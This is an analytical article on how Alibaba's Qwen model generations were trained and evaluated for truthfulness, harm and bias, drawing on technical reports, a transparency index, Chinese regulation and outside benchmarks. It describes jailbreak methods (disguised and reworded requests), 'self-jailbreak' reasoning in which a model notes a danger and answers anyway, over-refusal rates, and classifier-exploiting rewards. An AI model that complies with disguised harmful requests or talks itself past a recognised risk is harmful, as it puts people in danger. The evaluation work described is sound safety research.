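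For open-ended requests, Qwen3-VL's rewards target helpfulness, factual accuracy and appropriate style, whereas Qwen3's list had engagement in place of accuracy. The team also designed tasks, such as reading unusual clocks and counting objects where the obvious number is wrong, to correct false assumptions the model had picked up in SFT. For instance, a model that has mostly seen dogs with four legs may report four legs in a picture of a dog with five. These tasks have checkable answers, so the model is rewarded for describing what is in the picture instead of what is typical.

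Qwen3-VL's post-training does address harm, but in the SFT data, where rules remove examples that are off-topic or could lead to harmful content. This prevents the model from learning to imitate harmful answers, but it doesn't teach the model how to respond when a user asks for one.

The team does report one result on harm for Qwen3-Omni, from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests used as part of a test of spoken conversation. The non-thinking version scored 99.3 and the thinking version 97.2. The previous generation, Qwen2.5-Omni, had already scored 99.2, so the test can barely detect an improvement. Developers can also place a safety filter between the part of Qwen3-Omni that writes the text and the part that speaks it, which can stop a harmful reply without changing what the model has learned.

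## How much of the published recipes concerns truth, harm and bias

Alibaba has described the training data, feedback and tests for all three generations, so we can check where value-laden criteria appear in each description. In the table, "correct answers" means checks such as answer keys and code tests, which measure competence at least as much as truthfulness.

| | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
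| SFT data | Safety; correct answers | Correct answers; fact verification | Correct answers |
| Preference pairs | Safety and "values"; correct answers | Correct answers (offline pairs); truth, harm and bias (reward-model pairs) | Human preferences, by unpublished criteria |
| Reward criteria | Unpublished | Truth, harm and bias, with three others | Correct answers; accuracy when answering from documents |
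| Tests of the finished model | Harm | None for truth, harm or bias | Questions with false premises |

The last row leaves out general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, which all three generations have.

Yang and colleagues tested the finished Qwen2 with prompts about illegal behaviour, fraud, pornography and privacy, in several languages. They counted refusals as safe responses and reported no matching set of harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. They also mentioned red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, but gave no separate results for it.

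The Qwen team tested Qwen2.5's reward model on safety but did not run safety tests on the assistant it helped to train. The closest thing to a bias test in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* is BLEnD, which measures how well a model understands cultural subtleties. A model that knows Indonesian customs well could still treat Indonesians unfairly.

For Qwen3, the team tested one flagship model on questions with false premises. It also dropped TruthfulQA, which it had used to test the pre-trained Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models. Only the Qwen2.5 recipe mentions bias by name, in an instruction to labellers.

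### Counting the words

Word counts from the three reports give a rougher measure. They cover the main text, headings, tables and captions, but not the reference lists. They also exclude the one use of "bias" in each report that names a part of the neural network.

| Search terms | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| safety | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| safe, safer | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| harmless, harmlessness, harmful | 2 | 5 | 0 |
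| bias, debiasing | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| honest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| truthfulness | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| hallucination, hallucinatory | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| TruthfulQA | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| helpful, helpfulness | 1 | 4 | 2 |

In the passages on post-training, the words for safety, harm and bias occur four times for Qwen2, eight times for Qwen2.5 and never for Qwen3. On this count, Alibaba gave these values the most attention in Qwen2.5. Across the full reports, "safety" falls from 11 mentions to 3 to 1, but eight of the 11 in the Qwen2 report are in the table of contents, the passages on testing and the conclusion. The one mention in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* refers to the labels on pre-training text.

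The last row, included for comparison, shows that "helpful" and "helpfulness" are also rare. Alibaba clearly wants helpful models, so a low count is weak evidence that a goal matters little. A count of zero across a whole group of related words is somewhat stronger evidence, at least about what the team chose to write down.

### If truthfulness counts as competence

Much of this comparison depends on whether truthfulness counts as a value or as competence. If it counts as competence, two of Qwen2.5's six labelling criteria are value-laden instead of three. The count for Qwen2 changes little, because most of its entries concern safety. The count for Qwen3 changes the most, because its description of post-training then contains no value-laden criteria.

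It seems wrong to count every reward for a correct answer as training in truthfulness, since a model can be very good at geometry and still make up quotations. Counting them all would reverse the trend and make Qwen3 the generation trained most on values, because two of the four stages for its flagship models consist almost entirely of problems with checkable answers.

A better definition of truthfulness covers only tasks where the model has to recognise that it lacks grounds for an answer. Rejecting a false premise and admitting that a document leaves a question open both require this, but solving an equation doesn't. By this definition, truthfulness remains in one of the five target areas of Qwen3's General RL and in one test. The result for harm and bias is the same under all three definitions, because Alibaba names neither anywhere in Qwen3's post-training.

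### What these comparisons cannot show

Three of the six criteria concern truth, harm and bias, but this count does not measure their weight. Alibaba's definition of helpfulness already includes relevance, so the team could have dropped relevance as a separate criterion. That would have raised the share to three of five without changing any labels.

The amount of training on a topic is also different from its share. Suppose Qwen2's SFT set of 500,000 examples included 10,000 about safety, and the team reused all of them in Qwen2.5's set of 1 million. The share would fall from 2% to 1%, although the model would see as many safety examples as before. (The 10,000 is invented, since Alibaba has published no such figure.)

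The published lists of Qwen2.5's SFT data and Qwen3's General RL tasks are both incomplete, so the training may include topics that are missing from the reports. Some listed topics may also have very few training examples.

### The case that values lost ground

One explanation for the pattern is that values really lost influence as the role of checkable rewards grew. The team's stated aims for post-training changed in that direction. For Qwen2, the team wanted responses to agree with human values and aimed for a model that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". For Qwen2.5, it introduced post-training by presenting two advances, broader SFT data and two-stage reinforcement learning, though it still mentioned safety as a goal of the online stage. For Qwen3, it named two core objectives, which were controlling how much the model thinks and training the smaller models with less compute.

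The conclusions of the reports changed in a similar way. In 2024, Yang and colleagues listed "safety and responsibility" among the areas that had received extra attention in Qwen2. They also wrote that the model still had much room to become safer, especially on pornography. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 reports end with plans that don't include safety. The Qwen2.5 plans cover better data, multimodal models and reasoning, and the Qwen3 plans cover data, compression, very long inputs and reinforcement learning for agents.

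A team that wants reliable rewards will tend to expand the checkable part of its training, which mostly leaves out harm and fairness. As that part grows, harm may have less influence in training, even if nobody decides that it matters less.

The Qwen3 report is detailed enough that lack of space does not easily explain the omission. It describes how General RL rewards the model for using the right markers to separate its reasoning from its answer. Adding that the model should also refuse to help with a poisoning would have taken one more line.

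### The case that only disclosure shrank

The other explanation is that Alibaba kept training its models on values but published less about it. The strongest support is that it also published less about subjects unrelated to values, such as the overlap between test questions and training data. For Qwen2, Yang and colleagues published a table of the overlap for each test and the models' scores without the overlapping questions. For Qwen2.5, the team described how it removed overlapping text but gave no such table. For Qwen3, it disclosed no measure of overlap.

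The Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 reports also give training settings for SFT, including the number of epochs and the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights. The Qwen3 report gives none of these for post-training. Alibaba obviously still used a learning rate, so leaving a subject out of the report doesn't show that Alibaba had stopped working on it.

Alibaba could have specific reasons to keep safety training private:

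- **Sensitivity.** A list of harmful prompts and the rules for refusing them could help people get around those rules. In China, such a list could also reveal which political subjects the company tells its models to avoid.
- **Division of labour.** Another team at Alibaba may handle safety and not contribute to the technical reports.
- **Legal duty.** If the law requires certain safety work, the developers may see it as routine compliance and not as a research result.

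Some of the safety work may also have moved to pre-training, through the safety labels on Qwen3's pre-training text. A model trained on fewer harmful documents may need less correction later, but the team has not published how much text it removed for safety reasons.

Each of these reasons has a weakness. Sensitivity explains why Alibaba would withhold the prompts, but not why it would omit the subject, which Yang and colleagues covered in a few sentences without revealing anything sensitive. Publishing the percentage of harmful answers would hardly help an attacker. The Qwen team itself wrote the safety passages for Qwen2 and later built the Qwen3Guard safety classifiers, so a separate team does not do all of this work. A legal duty to do something is not usually a reason to hide it.

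### What Stanford's transparency index adds

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on what they disclose, giving 1 or 0 for each of many indicators. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs it. For the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* assessed the company mainly on its Qwen3 documents. These indicators bear on the training of values:

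| Indicator | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for people who create or label data | 0 | No instructions published |
| Stages of development | 1 | Stages described |
| Capabilities that post-training aimed to improve | 1 | Reasoning, format, preferences, tool use and others listed |
| Results of capability tests | 1 | Published with the model |
| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 0 | Alibaba's internal tests are not public |
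| Overlap between training and test data | 0 | Disclosed for Qwen2 but not for Qwen3 |
| Risks considered during development | 0 | Only scattered references to safety |
| Organisation of the staff | 0 | Only a list of contributors |
| Division of computing power among teams | 0 | Nothing published |

Alibaba disclosed which capabilities it trained for but not which risks it considered. Stanford CRFM holds the two disclosures to different standards. A developer gets the point for capabilities by listing those it specifically trained for, but the point for risks requires a complete list. The scores are therefore weaker evidence that values lost ground than they first appear, and Alibaba's 1 for capabilities doesn't mean that it named everything its post-training rewarded.

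Alibaba also scored 0 on naming its public data sources and on disclosing its computing power, energy use and costs. This suggests that the company is secretive in general, and it may withhold safety data for ordinary commercial reasons too.

Outsiders could check whether another team handles safety if they had an organisation chart or knew the share of computing power that goes to safety, but the scores for staff organisation and computing power are both zero. The index includes an invented sample answer in which a developer gives 15% of its computing power to safety, but no comparable figure is available for Alibaba.

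Alibaba's only test devoted to truthfulness in the finished Qwen3 is CounterFactQA, which uses questions with false premises. It is one of the internal tests that outsiders can't repeat, so they have to trust Alibaba's results.

The assessors worked from public documents and sometimes read them loosely. For example, they credit Alibaba with disclosing two post-training stages, apparently because the Qwen3 report names two objectives, but the report describes four stages and a separate distillation process. This doesn't affect the score. Because the index measures disclosure, it can't establish what Alibaba did without publishing it.

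### What Chinese law requires

The legal argument is stronger than the others in one respect, because the rules cover truth, harm and bias. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023, before Alibaba released any of the three generations. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that the law prohibits, such as incitement to overthrow the state, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity. They must take steps to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health when choosing training data and optimising the model. They must also take effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable.

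The Measures also require providers who label data during development to write clear, specific and workable rules, train their labellers and check samples of their work. Qwen2.5's six criteria could be a short version of such rules, though Alibaba doesn't present them that way.

In February 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee turned these duties into tests in a technical document called TC260-003. It lists 31 risks, including political content, discrimination, violations of other people's rights and inaccurate answers. A provider has to prepare three sets of questions and test a random sample from each:

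| Questions | Smallest sample | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

With the smallest samples, a model must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the 300 permitted ones. The permitted questions include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't pass by blocking those subjects altogether. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and uses the same kinds of tests.

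Given these rules, it is very unlikely that Alibaba ignored harm and bias in Qwen3, even though the technical report doesn't mention them. But the rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and compliance depends on the answer the user receives. A provider can block a question with a keyword list or a separate classifier before it reaches the model. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters. The Measures name further training as one way to correct a model that has produced illegal content, so some of the required behaviour is probably in the weights, but the rules don't specify how much.

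The rules also set a minimum, and they define harm partly in political terms. A model could pass by refusing questions about banned political movements and still be fairly easy to trick into writing a phishing email, as long as it got enough of the other questions right. Legal compliance therefore suggests that Alibaba did some work on values, but it is weaker evidence that Alibaba gave them much weight relative to helpfulness or style.

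The evidence supports a mixed explanation. Checkable rewards took up a larger share of the published recipe with each generation, and Alibaba also disclosed less about several parts of its training, including some unrelated to values. Both changes would make harm and bias less visible in the reports, but only the growth of checkable rewards would reduce the influence of these criteria on the model. The reports don't contain the figures needed to estimate by how much.

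### Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Qwen4-Max

The comparison is hard to extend to the later generations. Qwen3.5's technical report was still forthcoming in November 2026, so there is not yet an equivalent of the Qwen3 report to check for reward criteria or safety data. All three later generations came out after the national standard took effect, so the standard's tests are relevant to any public service in China that uses these models.

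Published weights only partly substitute for a published recipe. Stanford CRFM gave Qwen3 a point for open weights but none for its instructions to labellers. Since August 2026, anyone with enough hardware has been able to download the newer Qwen3.8-Max and measure how often it refuses dangerous requests or accepts false premises, but they can't tell from the weights which examples or rewards produced that behaviour.

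Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max, so outsiders can test it only through a hosted service. If the service refuses a request, they may not be able to tell whether the model learned to refuse in post-training or a filter blocked the answer.

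## How the released models behave on tests of harm, bias and truthfulness

Of the three technical reports, only Qwen2's gives a finished assistant's rate of harmful answers. Yang and colleagues collected prompts that tend to get past a model's safety training and tested them on Qwen2-72B-Instruct, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral. The table shows the percentage of each model's responses that were harmful.

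| Topic | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal acts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.87 |
| Fraud | 2.41 | 3.40 | 8.49 |
| Pornography | 22.91 | 23.63 | 33.82 |
| Privacy | 2.47 | 3.37 | 15.03 |

Qwen2 either matched GPT-4 or beat it by no more than one percentage point on every topic. Yang and colleagues don't state the number of prompts. If there were 100 per topic, a single response could account for each of these gaps. Qwen2's lead of 6 to 13 points over Mixtral is much less likely to be due to chance.

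The team has not published the prompts, the list of languages or the method of judging responses. It tested only the largest Qwen2 model and left out Llama-3-70B, which it included in most of its other tests. None of the four topics covers bias, self-harm or politics, and without harmless prompts the test can't detect over-refusal. Nearly a quarter of Qwen2's responses about pornography were judged harmful, but the team notes that even people find this category hard to judge, so some may be borderline. The team also gives no result for the model before post-training, so we can't tell how much of its caution post-training added.

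### Plain and disguised requests

In outside tests, later Qwen models responded very differently to harmful requests stated plainly and to requests that hid their purpose. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three distilled Qwen3 models before giving them any extra safety training, in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*. The table shows the percentage of safe responses.

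| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (mostly plain requests) | 96.5 | 98.7 | 99.0 |
| JBB-Behaviors (mostly plain requests) | 98.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| WildGuardTest (plain and disguised) | 67.6 | 72.7 | 77.2 |
| WildChat (real conversations with chatbots) | 38.8 | 43.6 | 55.2 |
| WildJailbreak (disguised) | 27.4 | 32.5 | 40.7 |

Qwen3-4B scores 98% for safety on one test and 27% on another. The score also depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues used the Qwen3Guard classifier and counted every response it rated "controversial" as harmful. In the Qwen team's own test of Qwen3-4B on WildJailbreak with thinking on, the safety rates from two judges differed by 15 points.

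Latif and colleagues rewrote harmful requests in 20 styles. Under the most effective style, the share of requests that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant fulfilled rose from 13.1% to 91.5%. The Qwen3 models reached at least 92.6% with thinking off and 97.9% with it on. These figures come from the worst style tested, so they are far above what an ordinary user would see. But they show that a model can refuse a plainly worded request and still fulfil it when it is reworded.

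The same researchers' main audit gives no sign that small Qwen models became safer from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, though it doesn't match the two generations by size. Small Qwen2.5 and Llama assistants gave unsafe answers to 10.8–21.8% of the prompts in one test and 5.7–19.3% in another. With thinking off, Qwen3-1.7B did worse than any of them, while Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B fell within these ranges. Three commercial models stayed between 2.5% and 5.5%.

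More training stages did not clearly make Qwen3 safer. Qwen3-32B went through General RL, while Qwen3-14B was trained by distillation. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports average harmfulness scores of 19.7 for the 32B model and 17.4 for the 14B model, where lower is better. This agrees with the similar scores in SafetyFlow.

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a Chinese-language test of a much larger and newer model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and three other Chinese models. They turned a Chinese company's internal safety policy into 538 plain prompts and 8,877 disguised versions, and each model answered all of them. Several AI models labelled the responses, and three safety experts checked samples.

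Of the four models, Qwen3.5 had the lowest overall rate of unsafe responses, 11.06%, and the highest rate was 28.43%. Rates ranged from 0.93% to 3.35% on plain prompts and from 11.68% to 30.05% on disguised ones, so the gap between plain and disguised requests also appears in a large recent Qwen model and its competitors. Qwen3.5 refused 53.05% of the time, so about a third of its responses were neither refusals nor clearly unsafe. A model can respond safely without refusing, for instance by explaining the danger or suggesting a legal alternative.

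### The effect of thinking

Latif and colleagues found that thinking made answers less safe in all four of the small Qwen3 models they tested. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, found the same in larger ones:

| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% |

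Other researchers got less consistent results. According to *SafeRBench* (2025), thinking increased risk in Qwen3-0.6B and in the 235-billion-parameter flagship, but made mid-sized models safer. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) describes a mixed effect across most reasoning models. Scoring may explain part of the disagreement. SafeRBench scores responses on risk and usability, so a vague harmful answer can score better than a detailed one, whereas a simple count of harmful responses treats both as failures. The evidence is most consistent for the smallest model, which was less safe with thinking in both studies that tested it.

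Mao and colleagues also looked for where the reasoning goes wrong. They gave several reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, used a classifier to find harmful answers, and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct check whether the reasoning mentioned the risk. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the reasoning mentioned the risk but the model still gave a harmful answer, which the researchers call self-jailbreak.

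In a self-jailbreak, a model recognises in its thinking block that a request is dangerous, then finds a reason to answer it. In 59% of Qwen3-32B's self-jailbreaks, the model treated a warning as enough and answered anyway. In another 37%, it reinterpreted the request as innocent, and the remaining 4% involved faulty logic. An innocent reinterpretation might occur when a user asks how to make chlorine gas to use against a neighbour, and the model notes the danger but then supposes that the user is a chemistry student and gives the instructions.

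Most of these failures therefore happen even though the models can recognise harm. Mao and colleagues suggest that training never gave the models a clear signal for when to withhold an answer. This is consistent with Qwen3's published recipe, in which the reasoning examples are purely technical. But DeepSeek's models showed the same pattern, so it isn't evidence of a problem specific to Alibaba's training.

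The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on reasoning in which they had corrected only the faulty steps. The 32B model's average score for harmful answers across five tests fell from 39.8 to 6.1, while its reasoning average fell only from 85.8 to 84.9. The main comparison includes no harmless prompts, so some of the improvement could come from the model refusing more often in general.

### Over-refusal

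The released Qwen3 models rarely refuse harmless requests. Wang and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models on five sets of harmless prompts that sound risky, such as "How do I kill a frozen program?" (an invented example). The models refused 5% to 6% of these prompts on average. They refused 3% to 4% on XSTest, a standard set, and 15% to 20% on OR-Bench-Hard, which is designed to be difficult.

A short reminder in the system prompt not to answer questions that violate regulations raised Qwen3-8B's average safety score from 68.9% to 84.2%, but it also raised the over-refusal rate from 5.1% to 12.7%. Training can make the models even more cautious. ThinkSafe's comparison models, which were trained to refuse harmful requests directly, refused 35.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts at 14 billion parameters and 39.2% at 32 billion.

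The Qwen3 models are relatively permissive by default, though a user can change this with one sentence. They answer nearly all harmless questions and, on the harder tests, many harmful ones. A developer who cares mainly about helpfulness might choose this balance deliberately, but it could also arise by accident if the safety training contained mostly plain requests.

### Political content, bias and truthfulness

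People disagree more about political content than about poison gas, so scores on political content need more careful interpretation. In *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, Willison (June 2024) described Leonard Lin's weekend of tests for the effects of Chinese government censorship on Qwen2. Willison noted that the model seemed very sensitive to differences in the prompt, so a single refusal or frank answer is weak evidence of how it behaves in general.

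*Walking the line*, from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes a comparison that included an early Qwen model. All the models struggled with questions that are sensitive in a particular region, but Qwen did best on them and Meta's Llama 2 did worst. One of the researchers attributed the Chinese models' advantage to some understanding of what is permissible in Chinese culture. Under that standard, avoiding a political subject can count as safe behaviour, though a tester who wants a full and accurate answer might mark the same response as a failure of truthfulness.

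For social bias, SafetyFlow measures how often a model responds harmfully to prompts about bias, but not whether it treats people equally in ordinary advice. To test equal treatment, a tester would have to ask the model which of two applicants for site manager to interview first, swap the applicants' sexes, and check whether the recommendation changes.

Truthfulness scores don't always rise with knowledge. Between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2, the 72-billion-parameter pre-trained model rose from 77.5 to 84.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but fell from 59.6 to 54.8 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on both tests, but the larger model's result suggests that TruthfulQA measures something other than how much a model knows.

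These scores come from models before post-training, so Qwen2's DPO stages can't explain them. They show that a base model can get worse on truthfulness while getting better at almost everything else. In Qwen3, fusion and General RL raised the score on questions with false premises, which is the clearest published case of post-training improving truthfulness in a Qwen model.

### Qwen3Guard and Alibaba's published definition of harm

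The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines harm in detail, which the three main reports do not. The Qwen3Guard classifiers have 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters and cover 119 languages and dialects. One version classifies a complete prompt or response, and another checks each token as a model generates it, so that software can stop a harmful answer partway through.

The policy has eight categories that apply to responses:

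- violence
- non-violent crime
- sexual content
- personal information
- suicide and self-harm
- unethical acts
- politically sensitive topics
- copyright violation.

A ninth category, which applies only to prompts, covers attempts to override a model's instructions. Qwen3Guard has no separate category for bias, which falls under unethical acts along with hate speech, insults, defamation and much else. The categories hardly cover truthfulness, except where false information concerns ethics or politics. For example, a made-up winner of a school chess tournament would not clearly fall under any of them.

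The political category covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures that could deceive the public. The Qwen team tested this category on an internal Chinese dataset of 1,412 prompts and 4,038 responses. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items a classifier flags with the share of flagged items that are harmful. On the political prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 in its strict setting, while the best of seven outside classifiers scored 48.3 and most scored below 20.

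Such a large gap suggests that Alibaba and other developers define political harm differently. Alibaba's written definition covers only falsehoods, but we can't check whether the internal dataset follows it or also includes accurate statements on forbidden subjects. Given China's legal requirements, this matters for anyone who plans to use Qwen3Guard as a reward, because the trained model could learn the same political standard.

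The team trained the classifiers on more than 1.19 million examples. Many of the unsafe responses came from a pre-trained Qwen2.5 model, because finished assistants rarely produce them. To stop the classifiers from reacting to single words, the team paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. It then labelled other examples by a vote among several Qwen models and compared the results with a small set labelled by people.

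In an early experiment, doubling the proportion of safe examples made the classifier more permissive about borderline cases, even though the written policy hadn't changed. As with a reward model, the mix of training data helped to set the standard the classifier applied. The team used this effect to train stricter and looser versions on different mixtures. When the versions disagreed about an example, the team labelled it "controversial", and users can choose whether to treat such cases as safe or unsafe.

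### Training models with Qwen3Guard

When the Qwen team used the classifier as a reward for Qwen3-4B, the results with thinking off were similar to those with thinking on. The guard-only reward again led the model to refuse almost everything, and the hybrid reward, which also counts helpfulness and penalises refusals, again avoided this:

| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | Before | Guard-only reward | Hybrid reward |
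|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| Safe, judged by WildGuard | 64.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Refusal rate | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Arena-Hard v2 (answer quality) | 9.5 | 8.5 | 10.7 |
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 19.1 | 19.5 | 18.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 41.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 |

The hybrid reward lowered performance less with thinking off than with thinking on, especially in science. The model's scores fell by 0.9 points in both mathematics and science and rose slightly in programming. The safety training may interfere more with long reasoning than with direct answers, although the experiment covers only one small model.

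The test set has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, but the team reports only a single refusal rate, so a low rate isn't the same as a low over-refusal rate. If the rate covers the whole set, the guard-only model refused about 2,135 prompts, including at least 135 harmless ones. The hybrid model refused only about 117, yet WildGuard rated nearly all its responses safe. It must therefore have answered most harmful prompts in a safe way, such as suggesting how to settle a dispute with a neighbour.

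Wang and colleagues built a reward that measures the two problems separately. Qwen3Guard gives one score for safety and, on harmless prompts that look sensitive, another for answering the question. These are the possible totals before penalties for technical errors:

| Prompt | Response | Safety | Answering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | 1.5 | none | 1.5 |
| Harmful | Unsafe | 0 | none | 0 |
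| Harmless but sensitive | Safe answer | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Harmless but sensitive | Unsafe answer | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Harmless but sensitive | Refusal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

On a harmless prompt, Wang and colleagues give an answer a higher total than a refusal, even if Qwen3Guard classifies the answer as unsafe. The Qwen team's hybrid reward usually ranks the refusal above an unsafe answer. Wang and colleagues can treat refusal as the bigger mistake because they have already sorted the prompts into harmful and harmless ones, but the result depends on that sorting being right.

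Their model also learned when to look up safety rules in a document with 107 entries. SFT first taught it to use the document, which raised Qwen3-8B's average safety score from 68.9% to 97.2% but also raised over-refusal from 5.1% to 15.0%. Reinforcement learning with the new reward then raised safety to 99.0% and cut over-refusal to 4.3%. The 4B and 14B models improved in the same way.

So at these sizes, safety improved a lot without more refusals of harmless questions. How much it improved is less certain, because Qwen3Guard both supplied the safety reward during training and scored the results. A model that had learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes would look safer than it is.

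### Whether later training erases safety

Safety that a model learns in one stage may weaken in the next, when training concentrates on something else. Latif and colleagues studied this in the 7-billion-parameter models of OLMo 3, an open family whose developers released versions from each stage of post-training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the pre-trained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests. In the ordinary assistant, SFT reduced this to 3.0%, DPO then increased it, and it was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. On their other test, the rate was 4.8% after SFT and 9.8% at the end. The final model kept most of the improvement but was less safe than the SFT version.

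Further training by outsiders can have a larger effect. VibeThinker-3B is a reasoning model built from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In a test with 200 harmful prompts and eight responses to each, 15.4% of its complete responses were unsafe, compared with 10.5% for the Qwen2.5 model.

Latif and colleagues reversed this with only 30 training prompts, half of them harmful. They repeatedly made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scored the copies' responses for safety and helpfulness, and moved the model's weights towards those of the better copies while keeping them close to their original values. The unsafe rate fell to 9.9%, while accuracy on a mathematics test fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. They ran the method only once and used the same judge for training and testing, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

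Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found more lasting effects of safety training in agents, which act through tools. Safety here mostly means carrying out legitimate requests carefully, such as freeing up disk space without deleting important files. Plaut tested four open models, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant, on 144 simulated tasks. All four did badly at first because they tended to act immediately instead of gathering information, which suggests that knowing when to ask before acting is a different skill from refusing harmful requests.

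Plaut then trained the models with DPO, first on pairs chosen for safety and then on pairs chosen for helpfulness. The share of the safety gain that remained is:

$$\text{Persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{help}}}{S_{\text{safe}} - S_{\text{help}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{both}}$ is the safety score after both rounds, $S_{\text{safe}}$ is the score after safety training alone, and $S_{\text{help}}$ is the score after helpfulness training alone. For example, invented scores of 1.84, 2.00 and 1.00, respectively, would give a persistence of 84%, which is also the average Plaut found.

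The method may explain part of this persistence. DPO holds a model close to a reference model, and in the second round Plaut used the safety-trained model as the reference. With a different reference, the model might have lost more of its safety. Plaut also found that models with higher safety scores consistently had lower helpfulness scores ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training on both at once produced another point on the same line, even though the data contained examples that were both safe and helpful. Wang and colleagues got a better combination in chat, but their task was different and their reward scored the two goals separately, so the results don't contradict each other.

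Another approach is to teach safety before post-training begins. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used pre-trained Qwen3 models to write a short document about each of up to 185,000 harmful and ordinary prompts. Each document set out the user's goal, relevant facts and possible consequences. The models also wrote reasoning that led from the document to an answer. The researchers then continued pre-training on the filtered text, about 200 million tokens. The table shows how often harmful prompts succeeded, followed by the average score on general abilities.

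| Pre-trained model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4% / 29.8 | 8.4% / 58.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% / 47.6 | 6.6% / 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% / 70.3 | 4.9% / 77.1 |

Some of the gain in general ability probably comes from learning to answer in a conversational format, which a pre-trained model does unreliably. The researchers count TruthfulQA among the general abilities, so they treat truthfulness as an ability rather than a safety property.

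The improvement in safety largely survived SFT on general data alone. Under GRPO with only general prompts and rewards, models with the extra training lost much less of their safety than models without it. This matters for Qwen3 because the two flagships go through a similar period of training on technical problems before General RL. If their early caution came from pre-training, reasoning RL could have reduced it. Alibaba has published no safety results from before and after that stage.

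### Why refusals don't reveal the reward weights

A model's refusal rate is not a reliable measure of how much its developers rewarded harmlessness. If Qwen3-32B refuses to explain how to make chlorine gas, it might have learned this from the general rewards in the last stage, from examples in SFT, or from text about such requests in pre-training. A distilled model such as Qwen3-14B could have copied the refusal from its teacher without any safety reward.

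Pre-training alone can produce a high refusal rate. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the pre-trained Qwen3.5-9B refused 97.5% of direct harmful requests and the finished assistant refused 100%. Post-training could have added only 2.5 points, so the assistant's score on direct requests is weak evidence of effective safety training. One likely reason for the pre-trained model's high refusal rate is that recent pre-training data contains many conversations with AI assistants, including their refusals. Earlier generations may have refused less before post-training, since the Qwen team found a pre-trained Qwen2.5 model useful as a source of unsafe responses.

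Rewards for qualities other than safety can also change how safely a model behaves. The OLMo 3 developers also released versions that had gone straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The pre-trained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 10.3% for a version trained on instruction following and 55.7% for one trained on general tasks. These versions differ in their data as well as their rewards, so Latif and colleagues don't treat the comparison as proof that the rewards caused the difference. Still, it could easily be wrong to infer a strong harmlessness reward from the 10.3%.

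A high rate of harmful answers to disguised requests doesn't prove that harmlessness had a low weight. If Alibaba trained mostly on plain requests that the model already refused, even a very large weight would have changed the model's behavior little.

The OLMo 3 comparison separates these influences better than a test of a finished model because it tracks one model family across training stages. The same comparison for Qwen would require model versions from before and after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and a record of the prompts used in each stage.
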